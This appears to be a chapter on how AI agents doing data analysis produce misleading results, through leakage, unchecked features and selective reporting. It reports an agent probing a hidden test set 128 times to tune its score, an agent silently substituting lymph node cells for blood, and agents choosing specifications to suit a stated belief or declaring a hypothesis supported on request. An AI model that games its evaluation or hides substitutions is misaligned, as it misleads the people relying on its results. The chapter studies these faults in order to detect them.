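The score can also mislead even when no information passes between the training and test data. If the agent dropped every patient without a blood test, the model's AUC would describe only patients who had one. This is close to what statisticians call sampling bias, a label Kapoor and Narayanan's list uses for several papers. They include it in their taxonomy because the score is then used to support a claim about people the model was not tested on.

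A good overall score can also hide a group for which the model fails. *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 30-day readmission model that had an AUC of 0.889 at one hospital. Among 4,617 test admissions there that shared one diagnosis code, its AUC was 0.478, slightly worse than guessing. If another hospital treated mostly patients of that kind, its staff would learn almost nothing from the overall AUC.

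### Two leaks in the readmission model

The hospital's headline AUC of 0.91 results from two leaks. As before, the figures are invented. One is a feature that counts follow-up calls. Nurses already phone some patients one, two and three weeks after discharge, and the agent found the calls in a table it could join by stay number. A patient who returns to hospital on day 5 misses the later calls, so a low count partly records the readmission. At discharge the count is zero for everyone.

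The analyst removes the feature and refits the model, and the AUC falls to 0.76. She then notices that the agent had split the data by stay. When she keeps each patient's stays together, the AUC falls to 0.71. Of the 360,000 pairs of test stays in the earlier example, the model now ranks about 255,600 correctly instead of 327,600. (The new test set would not contain exactly the same stays, but the comparison gives a sense of scale.)

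The leaking model would probably do worse than 0.71 if the hospital used it. It was fitted to data in which few calls meant a high risk, but every new patient would have a count of zero. The count could no longer separate patients, and having relied on it, the model would give too little weight to weaker but legitimate signals, such as earlier stays. It would also overestimate the risk of many patients, because every patient would look like someone who had missed their calls.

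### Which leaks inflate scores most

A taxonomy of leaks does not show which ones a practitioner should look for first. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) compares five kinds of leak under the same conditions, using eight data sets, three kinds of model and five random splits. For each combination of leak, data set, model and split, Sharma ran a correct analysis and one with only that leak, which gave 600 pairs. The difference within a pair shows how much the leak added to the AUC.

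| Leak | Average change in AUC, in points of 0.01 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Target encoding before the split | +2.42 | 0.62 to 4.89 |
| Feature selection before the split | +1.93 | 0.63 to 3.39 |
| Copies of 20% of test rows in the training data | +1.52 | 0.40 to 2.80 |
| Scaling before the split | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Filling gaps with medians before the split | −0.11 | −0.28 to 0.02 |

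Target encoding replaces a category with the average outcome of its members. For example, an agent might replace each patient's postcode with the readmission rate for that postcode. If a postcode has only two stays and one of them is a test stay, half of the rate comes from that stay's own outcome. With fifty stays, the share is one fiftieth. Sharma varied the size of the categories and found that, for logistic regression, the inflation was 5.87 points with about two rows per category and 0.61 points with fifty.

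The three leaks that raised scores either used test outcomes or put test rows into the training data. The size of the increase also depended on the kind of model. Duplicates added 2.55 points for random forests, which combine many decision trees and can fit individual rows closely, but only 0.65 points for logistic regression. Selecting features early added about 2.5 points for logistic regression and 0.74 for random forests.

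These averages should not be used as a standard correction for a leaking model. Sharma added random columns to the data so that any gain from feature selection or target encoding had to come from the leak, and real tables may behave differently. The effects also varied widely. Target encoding added 9.79 points on one data set and almost nothing on another, where the correct AUC was already close to 1. Filling in missing values was harmless when Sharma used medians, which ignore the outcome, but a method that estimates them from all the other columns, including the outcome, can carry test labels into the features. One of the four civil-war papers had filled in missing values in its training and test data together, and correcting this removed the apparent advantage of machine learning.

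Sharma also did not test the two leaks in the hospital's model, which were features recorded after the outcome and repeated records of the same person. Sharma notes that real leaks can have far larger effects than the ones in the table.

### Why agents select leaking features

Suppose an agent must maximise the AUC on validation data and may use any column in the table. It tries adding each column and keeps those that raise the score. A column that staff filled in after the outcome will usually raise the score more than any legitimate column, so the agent keeps it. The agent need not intend to deceive anyone, because the score does not penalise using information recorded after the outcome.

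Bao and colleagues built LeakBench to measure this tendency in models that predict whether a patient will die in hospital. One of its tasks uses invented patients, so the researchers know exactly which columns leak. The model has to predict at admission, but the table also contains length of stay, procedures and complications that arose later.

The first test used a simple program, with no language model, that at each step adds whichever column most improves the validation score. In all ten runs it selected every leaking column, and the first leaking column was on average about the third one it added. Replacing the AUC with a different measure of ranking made no difference.

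Next they tested four language models on their own computers, giving each a neutral request and one that stressed accuracy. Every model selected leaking columns under both requests, so pressure for accuracy was not needed to produce the fault. Larger models chose fewer leaking columns, but even the one with 14 billion parameters chose two. None of the requests stated when the prediction had to be made.

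The researchers then tested commercial models with increasingly strict instructions. In August 2026 they used DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o, both already old, and in September they repeated two of the conditions with newer models. The table gives the number of runs out of ten in which the agent used a leaking column.

| Instruction | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
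| Maximise the AUC | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Also: predict at admission and use nothing later | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Also: a checker will look for leakage | 5 | 0 | not tested | not tested |
| A checker reports faults and the agent revises | 0 | 0 | not tested | not tested |

The newer models followed the rule about prediction time every time they received it but never came up with it themselves, so the prediction time is one of the most useful facts a practitioner can include in a request. However, zero leaks in ten runs is compatible with a true leak rate of up to 31%, according to the study's confidence intervals, and full logs exist only for the September runs. In a single chat run, Claude Fable 5.1 did not leak with or without the rule, so not all current models have this fault.

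### Leakage in real hospital data

LeakBench also includes two sets of real records. One contains 430,731 adult admissions to a single American centre, which Bao and colleagues took from the research database MIMIC-IV. The model makes its prediction 24 hours after admission, so later laboratory results, procedures and length of stay all leak information from after that point. The simple column-adding program again selected such variables.

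The leak raised the AUC by only 0.07, but it raised the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) by 0.38. The AUPRC summarises what share of the patients flagged by a model die, across all cut-offs. When only 2% of patients die, a random ranking has an AUPRC of about 0.02 and an AUC of 0.5, so the AUPRC has much more room to rise. A reviewer who looked only at the AUC might consider an increase of 0.07 a normal result of careful work.

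The other set contains 1.79 million admissions to 12 Chinese hospitals, after the researchers excluded two hospitals whose recorded death rates were implausibly low. These records mark whether each diagnosis was already present at admission, which directly shows whether it was available for a prediction made at that time. A code-writing agent built on a 14-billion-parameter model used later diagnoses and reached an AUPRC of 0.28, compared with 0.14 without the leaking variables. The agent dropped these variables when the researchers explicitly told it to predict at admission.

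Bao and colleagues decided which fields count as available, and independent clinicians have not yet checked those decisions. But the decisions are hard to dispute for variables such as length of stay, which nobody can know at admission.

### A leak that reproduced a published result

A match between an agent's result and a published one can be misleading, even though it might reassure a practitioner. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe such a case in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*. They gave agents 100 research tasks based on published papers, and an AI judge calibrated against human experts examined the code, data and reports from 800 runs.

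In one task, an agent running on the model MiniMax M3 had to classify noisy signals. It generated its own data from a formula for a pulse that rises and then fades, using a different range of settings for each class. To clean up the signals before classifying them, it fitted the same formula to each one. This recovered the settings that defined the classes and made the classification almost trivial. Accuracy rose from 40% to 68.8%, the same 28.8-point gain that the original paper reported for this step. The final accuracy of about 90% also matched, and the agent took the agreement as validation.

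Fitting a curve to a signal is acceptable in itself, because an analyst could do the same to a new signal at prediction time. But the test signals came from the same formula that the agent fitted, while real signals would follow it only roughly. In Kapoor and Narayanan's terms, the agent tested its method on the wrong population. Its result therefore didn't independently support the paper, even though its numbers matched the paper's.

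The judge found successes of this kind, where an agent reached its target for the wrong reason, in 43.8% of the 800 runs. That category includes hidden bugs and luck as well as leakage. Another agent leaked test data more directly. Its task was to detect attacks on computer networks, and it called the scoring service 128 times to find the cut-offs that gave the highest accuracy on the hidden test data. Its score therefore no longer estimated accuracy on new data.

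### Checking when each value became available

The most direct way to find a leaking feature is a timestamp audit. The analyst lists the columns behind each feature and compares when each value was recorded with the prediction time. In the hospital example, this would immediately expose the count of follow-up calls, because every call is dated after discharge.

LeakBench automates the comparison. It gives each original column a 1 if its value is available at prediction time and a 0 if not, and a feature computed from several columns gets the lowest value among them. For example, the number of follow-up calls divided by the length of stay would get a 0, even though length of stay alone is legitimate. The check rejects any feature whose origin the agent does not declare. When the researchers gave the leaking columns harmless names, the check caught the leak in all ten runs, while a filter that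 searched for suspicious names caught none.

The check relies on accurate inputs, so it cannot detect a false declaration of a feature's origin. It also does not cover leaks from preparing the data before the split. Dates can mislead a human auditor too. If the hospital enters a diagnosis code three weeks after discharge but dates it to the day of admission, the code will appear to have been available from admission. To catch this, the analyst would need a log of when staff entered or changed each value, or a colleague who knows how the coding office works. A feature can also pass the audit but be wrong for another reason, such as a mistake in its units.

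### Splitting the data again

The analyst can test whether repeated patients inflate the score by splitting the data by patient, refitting the model and comparing the scores. She can do the same by date or hospital. The fall from 0.76 to 0.71 in the readmission example came from such a comparison. Some of the lost performance may have been legitimate, since a hospital does have some information about its returning patients. A small test set will also make the score vary by chance.

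Grouping the stays by patient will not expose the leak from the follow-up calls, because a readmission cuts the calls short for new patients too. Grouping also depends on reliable patient numbers. If the hospital issues a new number whenever someone registers under a married name, the same person can still appear in both the training and test sets.

### Analysing the code

Static analysis examines code without running it. In *LeakageDetector*, AlOmar, DeMario and colleagues (2025) built a static analysis tool for PyCharm, a Python editor. It looks for three patterns: training data that overlaps with test data, training and test data that are prepared together, and a test set that is used repeatedly. It highlights the lines involved and proposes a correction, such as moving the train-test split above the step that selects features.

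The tool cannot detect leaks that depend on what a column means. AlOmar and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a person's yearly salary from data that include the monthly salary. The code can be flawless, and only someone who understands the two columns will recognise the leak. For the same reason, the tool would not flag a count of follow-up calls.

The tool also needs a human to finish its corrections. When code reuses a test set, the tool renames the variables and leaves a note for the programmer to load new test data. An agent that accepted the new names and ignored the note would still be using the old data. In a small evaluation, eight volunteers tried the tool on their choice of 31 files and answered a survey. AlOmar and colleagues relied on an earlier study for the accuracy of the underlying analysis.

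Software can also block a leaking step before it runs, as *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (2026) proposes. The paper argues that agents now write analyses faster than people can review them, and that reporting checklists have not kept leaked results out of later summaries of the evidence. But the software is guaranteed to block only the kinds of leakage that its rules cover.

### Asking another agent to check

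A language model can read column names and descriptions, so in principle it can detect leaks that depend on what the columns mean. MLE-STAR (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), an agent system from Google Cloud and the Korean university KAIST, includes an agent that checks for leakage. Before running a program, the system extracts the code that prepares the data and passes it to the checker, which rewrites the code if it finds a leak. In one example, the program had filled missing values with the median of the combined training and test data, and the checker changed it to use the training data alone.

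Nam and colleagues also report results without the checker from a public competition to predict which passengers of a fictional spaceship had been transported to another dimension. As the agent refined its solution, accuracy rose from 0.819 to 0.868 on the validation data but fell from 0.803 to 0.734 on the test data. Someone watching only the validation score would have thought the solution was steadily improving. The agent had built features from the outcome column, which was missing from the test data.

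This is a single competition, and the study does not report what share of leaks the checker finds. The checker reads only the extracted block, so it can miss a leak elsewhere in the program, such as where the agent chooses a cut-off. It also lacks facts that are not in the code or the task description. Unless someone supplies the fact that nurses make their follow-up calls after discharge, the checker can only infer the timing from the column's name.

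### Running the analysis again

Rerunning an analysis is a poor test for leakage, because the rerun repeats the leak. *Beyond the Text* (2026) examined 96 collections of code and results from AI agents that wrote research papers. Data or label leakage was among the most common faults, with seven cases. The reported numbers could be reproduced in 33 collections, but eight of these contained code that did not support the claims in the agent's paper.

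The hospital can instead run the finished model on patients as they leave, store the scores without acting on them, and wait 30 days for the outcomes. The model then receives only what the records contain at discharge, so every count of follow-up calls is zero and information recorded later can't improve the predictions. The analyst can compare the new AUC with 0.91 before nurses rely on the scores. A lower AUC could also come from a change in the patients or their treatment, so she would still have to find the cause.

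## Feature engineering that nobody checks

The analyst has removed the readmission model's two leaks. The model now has an AUC of 0.71, and all its remaining features pass the timestamp audit. The audit shows that the hospital would have these values at discharge, but not that the agent understood them. Feature engineering, which turns raw columns into inputs for a model, depends on facts about the hospital that its database often leaves out. An agent can get these facts wrong without triggering an error message, and oversight then relies on the practitioner knowing the correct ones.

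### What a feature assumes

An analyst who accepts the feature "last sodium reading" also accepts four assumptions. The first is that the column holds sodium concentrations, all in the same unit. The second is that staff recorded them consistently, so that a blank on one ward means the same as a blank on another. The third is that the readings will keep their meaning once the hospital starts using the model, even if the laboratory changes its procedures. The fourth is that the hospital is entitled to use the readings for this purpose.

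Held-out data do not test these claims directly, because an agent that misreads a column will misread it in the test stays too. The score shows only whether the feature helps predict readmission in those records, and a badly built feature can still help. Unlike leakage, such errors often lower the score or leave it unchanged, so the analyst can't find them by looking for a suspiciously high score.

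### Three faulty features in the readmission model

In an invented example, a hospital's laboratory staff enter 999 in the sodium column when they cannot use a sample. The code makes up 3% of the entries, and the agent treats it as a concentration. The actual readings average 138 millimoles per litre, so the overall average becomes 0.97 × 138 + 0.03 × 999, or about 164, which would be an emergency in a real patient. If the agent fills blanks with the average, every patient with a blank entry is assigned 164. The damage depends on the kind of model. A decision tree can separate values above 500 from the rest, but a logistic regression has to fit a single slope to both the readings and the codes.

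The agent also builds a feature called "number of medicines". It joins the prescriptions and the blood tests to each stay and counts the rows. A patient with 5 medicines and 12 blood tests has 60 rows after the joins, and one with 10 medicines and 2 tests has 20. The patient with fewer medicines therefore gets the higher count. The feature may still improve the score, because sicker patients tend to have more of both. The agent could have avoided this error by counting medicines before joining the tables.

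The agent computes "blood tests in the last three days" correctly, but the count partly reflects each ward's habits. In the hospital's records, 20% of patients with at least three tests returned, compared with 8% of the others, because doctors test the patients they are worried about. When the surgical wards start testing everyone daily, surgical patients with a true risk of 8% look like the 20% group, and nurses phone them before sicker patients. No check on the older records could have revealed this. A monthly chart of the feature's average would show the jump, but only someone who knew about the new routine could explain it.

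When the analyst corrects the sodium and medicine features, the AUC rises from 0.71 to 0.72, a change small enough to be due to chance. Anyone who judged the features by the AUC would have had little reason to examine them.

The model also has no feature for whether anyone at home can look after the patient, which the ward nurses would consider an obvious one to include. The nurses write this in their notes, but the agent used only the tables. Because the code contains no errors, a reviewer can read all of it without noticing the omission.

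### Mixed units and stand-ins for protected traits

Mixed units are easy to find when the conversion factor is large. Values for creatinine, a measure of kidney function, are about 88 times larger in micromoles per litre than in milligrams per decilitre, so a simple chart would show two separate groups. Mixed pounds and kilograms are harder to find because they differ only by a factor of 2.2, and an adult could weigh 150 pounds or 150 kilograms.

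A result can also be on an unexpected scale even when the data are consistent. In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, the study of eye patients, the reference analysis gave the effect of initial vision as 43% for every five letters on the eye chart. Five of the agent's runs gave it as 7.5% per letter. The figures agree, because 1.075 to the fifth power is about 1.44, but a clinician who expected the usual five-letter steps would think the effect was about a sixth of its real size.

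A feature that predicts well may still be one the hospital is not allowed to use. Deleting the column for sex or ethnicity does not solve this, because other columns can carry the same information. Hollmann, Müller and Hutter (2023) demonstrated this in *Large Language Models for Automated Data Science* with an invented data set for telling doctors from nurses by first name. They gave GPT-4 a deliberately biased sample of six names, in which all the doctors had typically male names and all the women's names ended in "a". GPT-4 proposed a feature for names ending in "a", with the explanation that such names might be more common among women.

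The explanation made the problem easy to spot. But the system in that study keeps features that improve its validation score, so it would keep this one if the real data contained the same bias. The score also doesn't show whether a feature is appropriate to use. A hospital may have a medical reason to use a patient's sex, while an employer sorting job applications would usually have no good reason to use an applicant's.

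### How language models generate features

The name example comes from the tests of CAAFE, an early system in which a language model writes features. Older programs combined columns mechanically and ignored their names. CAAFE gives the model a description of the data, the column names and types, the share of missing values and ten sample rows. The model writes code for a new feature and a comment explaining why it should be useful. The system then fits a classifier with and without the feature on ten random splits, keeps the feature if performance improves on average, and repeats the process ten times.

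With GPT-4, CAAFE raised the average AUC on 14 data sets from 0.798 to 0.822. About 77% of that gain came from a single data set of final tic-tac-toe positions, where the task is to predict whether "x" has won. GPT-4 wrote features that count winning lines, and the AUC rose from 0.699 to 0.954. Another 11% came from a data set about a balance scale. The average gain on the other twelve data sets was only 0.003. CAAFE therefore helped most on two data sets where a fixed rule determines the outcome and the description supplied with the data explained much of that rule.

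Hollmann and colleagues acknowledge that their rule for keeping features includes no statistical test, so a worthless feature can pass by luck. They also warn that the model can write a convincing explanation for a feature that has no basis in reality.

Many successors followed. OCTree, introduced in *Optimized Feature Generation for Tabular Data via LLMs with Decision Tree Reasoning* (2024), also shows the model how earlier features scored and what rules a decision tree found in the data. It outperformed CAAFE in the paper's own tests. By June 2026, there were enough methods for *LATTEArena* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) to break 15 of them into interchangeable parts for comparison. *Human-LLM Collaborative Feature Engineering for Tabular Data* (2026) added human preferences between proposed features. With one kind of classifier, its method reduced errors by 7.24% without this feedback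 and 8.96% with it, relative to the best competing method. The benefit of the feedback was modest, but the people who know most about a data set may be able to offer more than preferences.

### A preference for simple operations

Some useful features require grouping. Six days in hospital may be long for an appendix operation and short for a broken hip, so an analyst might compare each stay with the average for its diagnosis. Küken, Purucker and Hutter (2024), in *Large Language Models Engineer Too Many Simple Features for Tabular Data*, tested whether language models propose such features. They gave four models a list of 21 operations and compared the models' choices on 27 data sets with those of OpenFE, a program that generates many candidate features and discards the weak ones.

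OpenFE most often grouped rows and ranked them within each group. GPT-4o-mini most often used multiplication, which produced 32% of its features, and five operations accounted for 94% of them. Features from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash lowered the average AUC by 0.5% and 1.2%, respectively, while OpenFE's raised it by 0.6%. Two smaller models used grouping more often and produced slight gains. The system accepted only features that improved the validation score, but the losses on test data still occurred. *LLM-FE* (2025) found a similar pattern in CAAFE, where multiplication and division made up to 75% of the operations.

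These models are old, so the exact percentages probably don't apply to current ones. Later evidence is also mixed. Participants in an October 2025 data science competition reported that agents often proposed complicated features, which lowered their validation scores. A feature's complexity is therefore a poor guide to its quality, and reviewers will find it more useful to ask what fact about the patients or the hospital the feature is supposed to capture.

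### What human teams added in AgentDS

That competition was AgentDS, which Luo, Du and colleagues (*AgentDS Technical Report*, 2026) organised to compare people using AI with AI working alone. It had 17 challenges in six fields, including health care, insurance and banking. Over ten days, 29 teams with 80 members in total could use any AI tools they liked. The organisers later ran AI systems on the same challenges without human help.

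| System working alone | Overall score | Rank among 29 teams |
|---|---|---|
| MorphMind (agent) | 0.510 | 9th |
| Claude Code (agent) | 0.458 | 10th |
| GPT-5.5 (single prompt) | 0.415 | 11th |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (single prompt) | 0.391 | 11th |
| Julius AI (agent) | 0.382 | 11th |
| GPT-4o (single prompt) | 0.183 | 14th |

The best team scored 0.860. On each challenge, the top entry received 1, lower entries received proportionally less, and teams that did not enter received 0. If every team had entered every challenge, a typical score would have been about 0.5, but the median was 0.156, so many teams must have skipped some. MorphMind's ninth place therefore somewhat overstates how well it did. Its score means it did about as well as an average entrant on a typical challenge. It beat about three quarters of the entrants on the challenge to predict hospital readmission.

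According to the teams' reports, people contributed most by deciding what to build. In health care, several teams compared vital signs with medically normal ranges and added measures of their stability and recovery. Others used business rules, such as thresholds for credit risk. Some teams chose a model with a slightly lower validation score because they suspected that the top-scoring one had overfitted. The agents tended to run a standard analysis on the main table and made poor use of the images, documents and other files that came with it.

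The organisers designed the challenges to reward this kind of insight. They generated synthetic data, hid important information in the additional files, and checked that standard methods did poorly without it. The competition can show that agents miss such information, but not how often real data contain it. The agents had ten minutes for each challenge, while a team had ten days and up to 100 submissions. Because every team could use AI, the results do not support the report's conclusion that people with AI outperform people working alone.

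The human features also required different kinds of knowledge. Luo and colleagues point out that the normal range of a heart rate could not be learned from the data. That range is in any medical textbook, and a language model almost certainly has the information, but the agents failed to apply it. A practitioner could correct this with one sentence in the request, whereas an agent could not work out from general knowledge what 999 means in one hospital's laboratory.

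### Errors of domain grounding

In *DSGym*, Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined failures of this kind in research data. They wrote 90 bioinformatics tasks based on published studies, and the best model they tested answered 43% correctly. They then assigned a main cause to 50 failed attempts from each of four models. For each model, between 85% and 96% were errors of domain grounding, in which the agent misinterpreted a concept from the field or misused its specialist software. On general data analysis, the same models failed mostly because of poor planning or gaps in statistical knowledge.

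In one task, GPT-5.1 had to compare gene activity in two types of breast cell, LHS and LASP. It selected the cells using columns named "LHS_sub" and "LASP_sub", but those columns contained subtypes. The main cell type was in a column called "author_cell_type". GPT-5.1 named the wrong gene, and nothing in its code indicated a problem.

Another task was to measure the difference between cells from blood and lung, but the data contained no blood cells. An agent running on Qwen3-Coder used lymph node cells instead and got 0.176, but didn't mention the substitution in its answer. The experts made a better-informed substitution, using cells from the spleen, a common substitute for blood, and got 0.067. A practitioner who asked about blood would want to know that the data had none before receiving either number.

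These are percentages of failures, not of all attempts, and they come from models from late 2025. Newer models may avoid misusing software without knowing anything more about the data. The cell-type mistake is harder to eliminate because it depends on how one research group named its columns.

### Whether the practitioner knows better

In one run of the eye study, the agent reversed the direction of an effect and reported that patients with better initial vision "paradoxically" kept good vision for a shorter time. It explained the result instead of looking for a bug. An eye specialist would probably have been suspicious at once. In another run, the agent concluded that one drug was better for reaching good vision, although the reference analysis had found no such effect. The researchers rated eight of the 17 written summaries as fully satisfactory.

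But the study also found faults in the experts' work. When the researchers tested the published reference analysis, several variables violated an assumption of its statistical model, and the code did not account for some eyes belonging to the same patient. Specialists who knew the disease and the data had missed both problems. When the researchers later asked the agent to run such checks, in two runs it also corrected violations of the assumption without being asked.

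*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides stronger evidence that a model can surpass experts in general method. It used eight machine learning tasks, such as choosing training data or adjusting an existing model. A person or an AI model decided which experiments to run, and the same coding agent ran them all. The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

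Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much computing time each participant needed to reach a given score. If the best expert needs 40 hours on a graphics processor and a model needs 20, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each task, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

The experts remained better at judging whether an improvement was real. The strongest first measured how much the score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

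AgentDS and TasteVal differ in almost every respect, which may explain why they seem to contradict each other. TasteVal used newer models and allowed up to 40 hours of computing, while the agents in AgentDS ran on Claude Opus 4.7 for ten minutes. A stronger model with more time might have done much better in AgentDS. The tasks also required different knowledge. TasteVal gave participants clear instructions and a validation set like the test set, so a model could learn what worked by trying it. The readmission analyst can't discover by experiment that 999 means an unusable sample, or that the surgical wards are about to change their routine.

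In another TasteVal test, which was closer to ordinary analysis, the researchers hid the scoring method and the validation data on four tasks, so the models had to devise their own measure of progress. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the expert level to 0.54 times. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the comparison favours the experts because they had worked with the scoring visible. But the result suggests that part of the models' advantage depends on someone else defining success correctly.

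### Putting local knowledge into the analysis

It is therefore doubtful that the reviewer knows enough about general method. An analyst who rejects an agent's choice of model or experiment because it is unfamiliar may be replacing a better decision with a worse one. Her advantage is knowing how the hospital's data arose, though she may know only part of what matters. A laboratory technician knows about the 999s, a ward nurse knows which patients live alone, and the coding office knows when a diagnosis code changed. An agent that has read the hospital's documentation may have more of this information than an analyst who joined last month.

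For each feature, she can write down which column it comes from, its unit, its codes for missing values, who enters it, and any changes in how they enter it. If she can't fill in an entry, she can ask a colleague. She can also follow a few patients from the original records to the final table, which would reveal errors such as a count of 60 for a patient with 5 medicines. To find missing features, she has to start from the patients instead of the code, for instance by asking nurses why the last ten returning patients came back.

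Once the analyst has written these facts down, the agent can use them too, but it may not follow them. In one run of the eye study, the agent included the number of injections even though its plan had excluded it. The analyst has to compare her list with the features in the final code, because the code may not match even a correct plan.

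## Sound-looking analyses chosen for their result

An analysis can mislead an analyst even after she has checked it for leakage and badly built features. For example, her colleagues might run the agent twenty times to estimate the effect of home nursing and send her only the run with the largest effect. That run might cover patients over 65, leave out planned returns to hospital, and adjust for age, diagnosis and earlier stays. She finds no mistake because the code does what the report describes, and the run contains no record of how her colleagues chose it.

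### Specification search and robustness checks

A specification is one full set of analysis choices, including the sample, variables, model and test. Specification search means trying many specifications and reporting those with the preferred results. A robustness check can involve the same runs, but its purpose is to learn how much the conclusion depends on the choices. The analyst therefore reports all the runs, or picks the main one by a rule that ignores the results. If twenty runs gave estimates ranging from a 1-point rise in readmissions to a 6-point fall, an analyst doing a robustness check would report that range, while an analyst searching for a large fall would report only the 6-point estimate.

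An analyst can search for a favourable result without meaning to, even if she fits only two models. If she expects home nursing to help, she may take a disappointing first estimate as a sign of an unfair comparison, adjust for another variable, and stop once the result looks right. She would have kept the first estimate if it had been favourable. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this problem the garden of forking paths.

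### How twenty tests produce a false positive

Researchers often judge an estimate by its p-value, which is the probability of getting an estimate at least as far from zero if there were no real effect. By convention, they call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. If home nursing has no effect, one test gives a false positive 5% of the time. The chance of at least one false positive in k independent tests is

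1 − 0.95ᵏ

For 20 tests this is 1 − 0.358, or about 64%. It exceeds 50% with 14 tests and 99% with 100.

The hospital's twenty runs are not independent, because they use many of the same patients. If the tests were perfectly correlated, they would all give the same result, and the chance of at least one false positive would stay at 5%. Suppose instead that the test statistics are normally distributed and every pair has a correlation of 0.5. The chance is then about 42%, and at a correlation of 0.9 it is about 16%. Correlation therefore reduces the problem, but even 16% is about three times the error rate a reader would assume. Changing the outcome or the group of patients will also produce less correlated results than only adding one adjustment.

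### Agents with opposing beliefs

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) tested whether a stated belief could influence which specification an agent chose. They used four questions on which researchers disagree, each with its own data set: whether immigration affects public support for the welfare state, whether coffee affects health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index.

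For each question, they wrote two short paragraphs expressing opposing beliefs and put one in the agent's standing instructions. For immigration, one paragraph described a scientist who wanted much tougher laws, and the other a scientist who wanted much looser ones. Both versions ended by telling the agent to analyse the data rigorously, and neither asked for a particular result.

Each agent was Claude Code running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It worked in ten rounds, fitting ten specifications in each and using the earlier results to decide what to try next. It then picked the result of one of its 100 specifications as its main finding. Twenty agents ran for each combination of belief and question, producing 160 reports in total. Each run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68.

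On immigration, the agents' conclusions leaned toward their beliefs. The agents estimated how much support for welfare changes when the immigrant share of the population rises by one point, and the two groups' average estimates differed by 2.0 percentage points. Among 42 human research teams that had analysed the same survey, the gap between opponents and supporters of immigration was 2.8 points. Miao and colleagues also shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real link with welfare support, but the two groups of agents still differed by 0.8 points.

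The other three data sets showed the same pattern. Agents with a favourable view of coffee reported more favourable effects than those with an unfavourable view. In the social media and gut bacteria data, agents told to believe in an effect reported larger effects than sceptical agents.

The agents' logs show how the gap on each question arose. In the first round, the two groups had nearly identical results. The results diverged as the agents chose what to try next, and the gap widened again when each agent picked its final specification. In one case, two agents with opposing beliefs got essentially the same small negative estimates on immigration but reacted differently, and a human statistician might defend either reaction. The anti-immigration agent treated the estimates as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between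 countries had distorted them, and switched to models that remove such differences.

The choice of immigration measure mattered most. Estimates tended to be negative with the number of immigrants living in a country and positive with recent migration. Pro-immigration agents used recent migration more often, so their belief influenced their results before they chose which one to report.

### How reviewers judged the analyses

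A second AI system, running on GPT-5.4, reviewed the 160 reports and passed 137 of them (86%). The gaps described above come only from reports that passed. Reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics then assessed 40 of the analyses, ten from each question, five for each belief. Three reviewers judged whether each analysis contained an error so serious that nobody should trust the estimate. They did not know that an AI had produced the analyses or which belief the agent had. Thirty-one of the 40 (78%) passed by majority vote, including analyses from both sides of every question.

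The pass rate is weak evidence that the analyses were correct. The reviewers saw a structured summary of each specification, with no code or logs, so they could not have noticed a faulty join or a misread missing-value code. They also disagreed with one another. Only 69% of individual ratings were favourable, and agreement between reviewers, corrected for chance, was 0.30, where 1 is perfect.

The limits of the summary matter less for detecting selection, because the final code would not have revealed it either. Each summary described one specification and gave no sign that the agent had fitted 99 others, and Miao and colleagues had told each agent to write a script that reproduced only its chosen result. A reviewer would have needed the log of the whole search.

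### Comparing a result with the alternatives

Miao and colleagues propose measuring how unusual a reported result is compared with the results of other analyses that someone could reasonably have run. For the immigration question, they collected the specifications that agents tried under pro-immigration, anti-immigration and neutral instructions. Of the more than 6,000 specifications, 4,392 passed the AI review, and 71% of those gave negative estimates.

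A result's "m-value" is twice the share of these specifications whose results are at least as far out in the same tail. If 4 of 200 reasonable specifications gave an effect of home nursing at least as large as the reported one, the reported effect's m-value would be 2 × 4/200 = 0.04. An m-value differs from a p-value in that it describes how results vary when the analysis changes and the data stay fixed, rather than the reverse.

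In the immigration data, the choice of analysis affected the estimates more than chance variation did. The middle 95% of the agents' estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average 95% confidence interval of a single analysis, and included significant results in both directions. Of 897 specifications the human teams reported, 13.5% had m-values below 0.05, versus an expected 5% if the teams had drawn them at random from the agents' specifications. Selective reporting could explain the excess, but so could differences in method, since about a fifth of the human specifications used kinds of model that the agents never tried.

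The comparison cost only about $100, but its outcome depends on which analyses it includes. Adding agents with more extreme beliefs could make an extreme result look ordinary. An unusual result can also be correct. If most of the hospital's specifications counted planned chemotherapy as a readmission, the one that correctly excluded it might be the outlier.

### Instructions to find support

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) also studied the immigration question and separated an agent's estimates from its written verdict. It used Claude Code running on Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex running on GPT-5.5. Each agent completed 20 runs under each of three requests. The first was neutral. The second told the agent that it believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. The third told it to explore defensible alternatives and select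 the results that best matched that hypothesis.

The stated belief had little effect. Both agents' average estimates moved from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations, slightly away from the belief. Runs supporting the hypothesis rose from 2 to 5 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex, but these increases could easily be due to chance.

The instruction to find support raised the number of Claude Code runs that declared the hypothesis supported from 2 to 18 out of 20. The share of its estimates that were significantly negative rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%, a change within the margin of error. Codex's supportive verdicts rose only from 3 to 5, and its share of significantly negative estimates from 23.4% to 24.7%.

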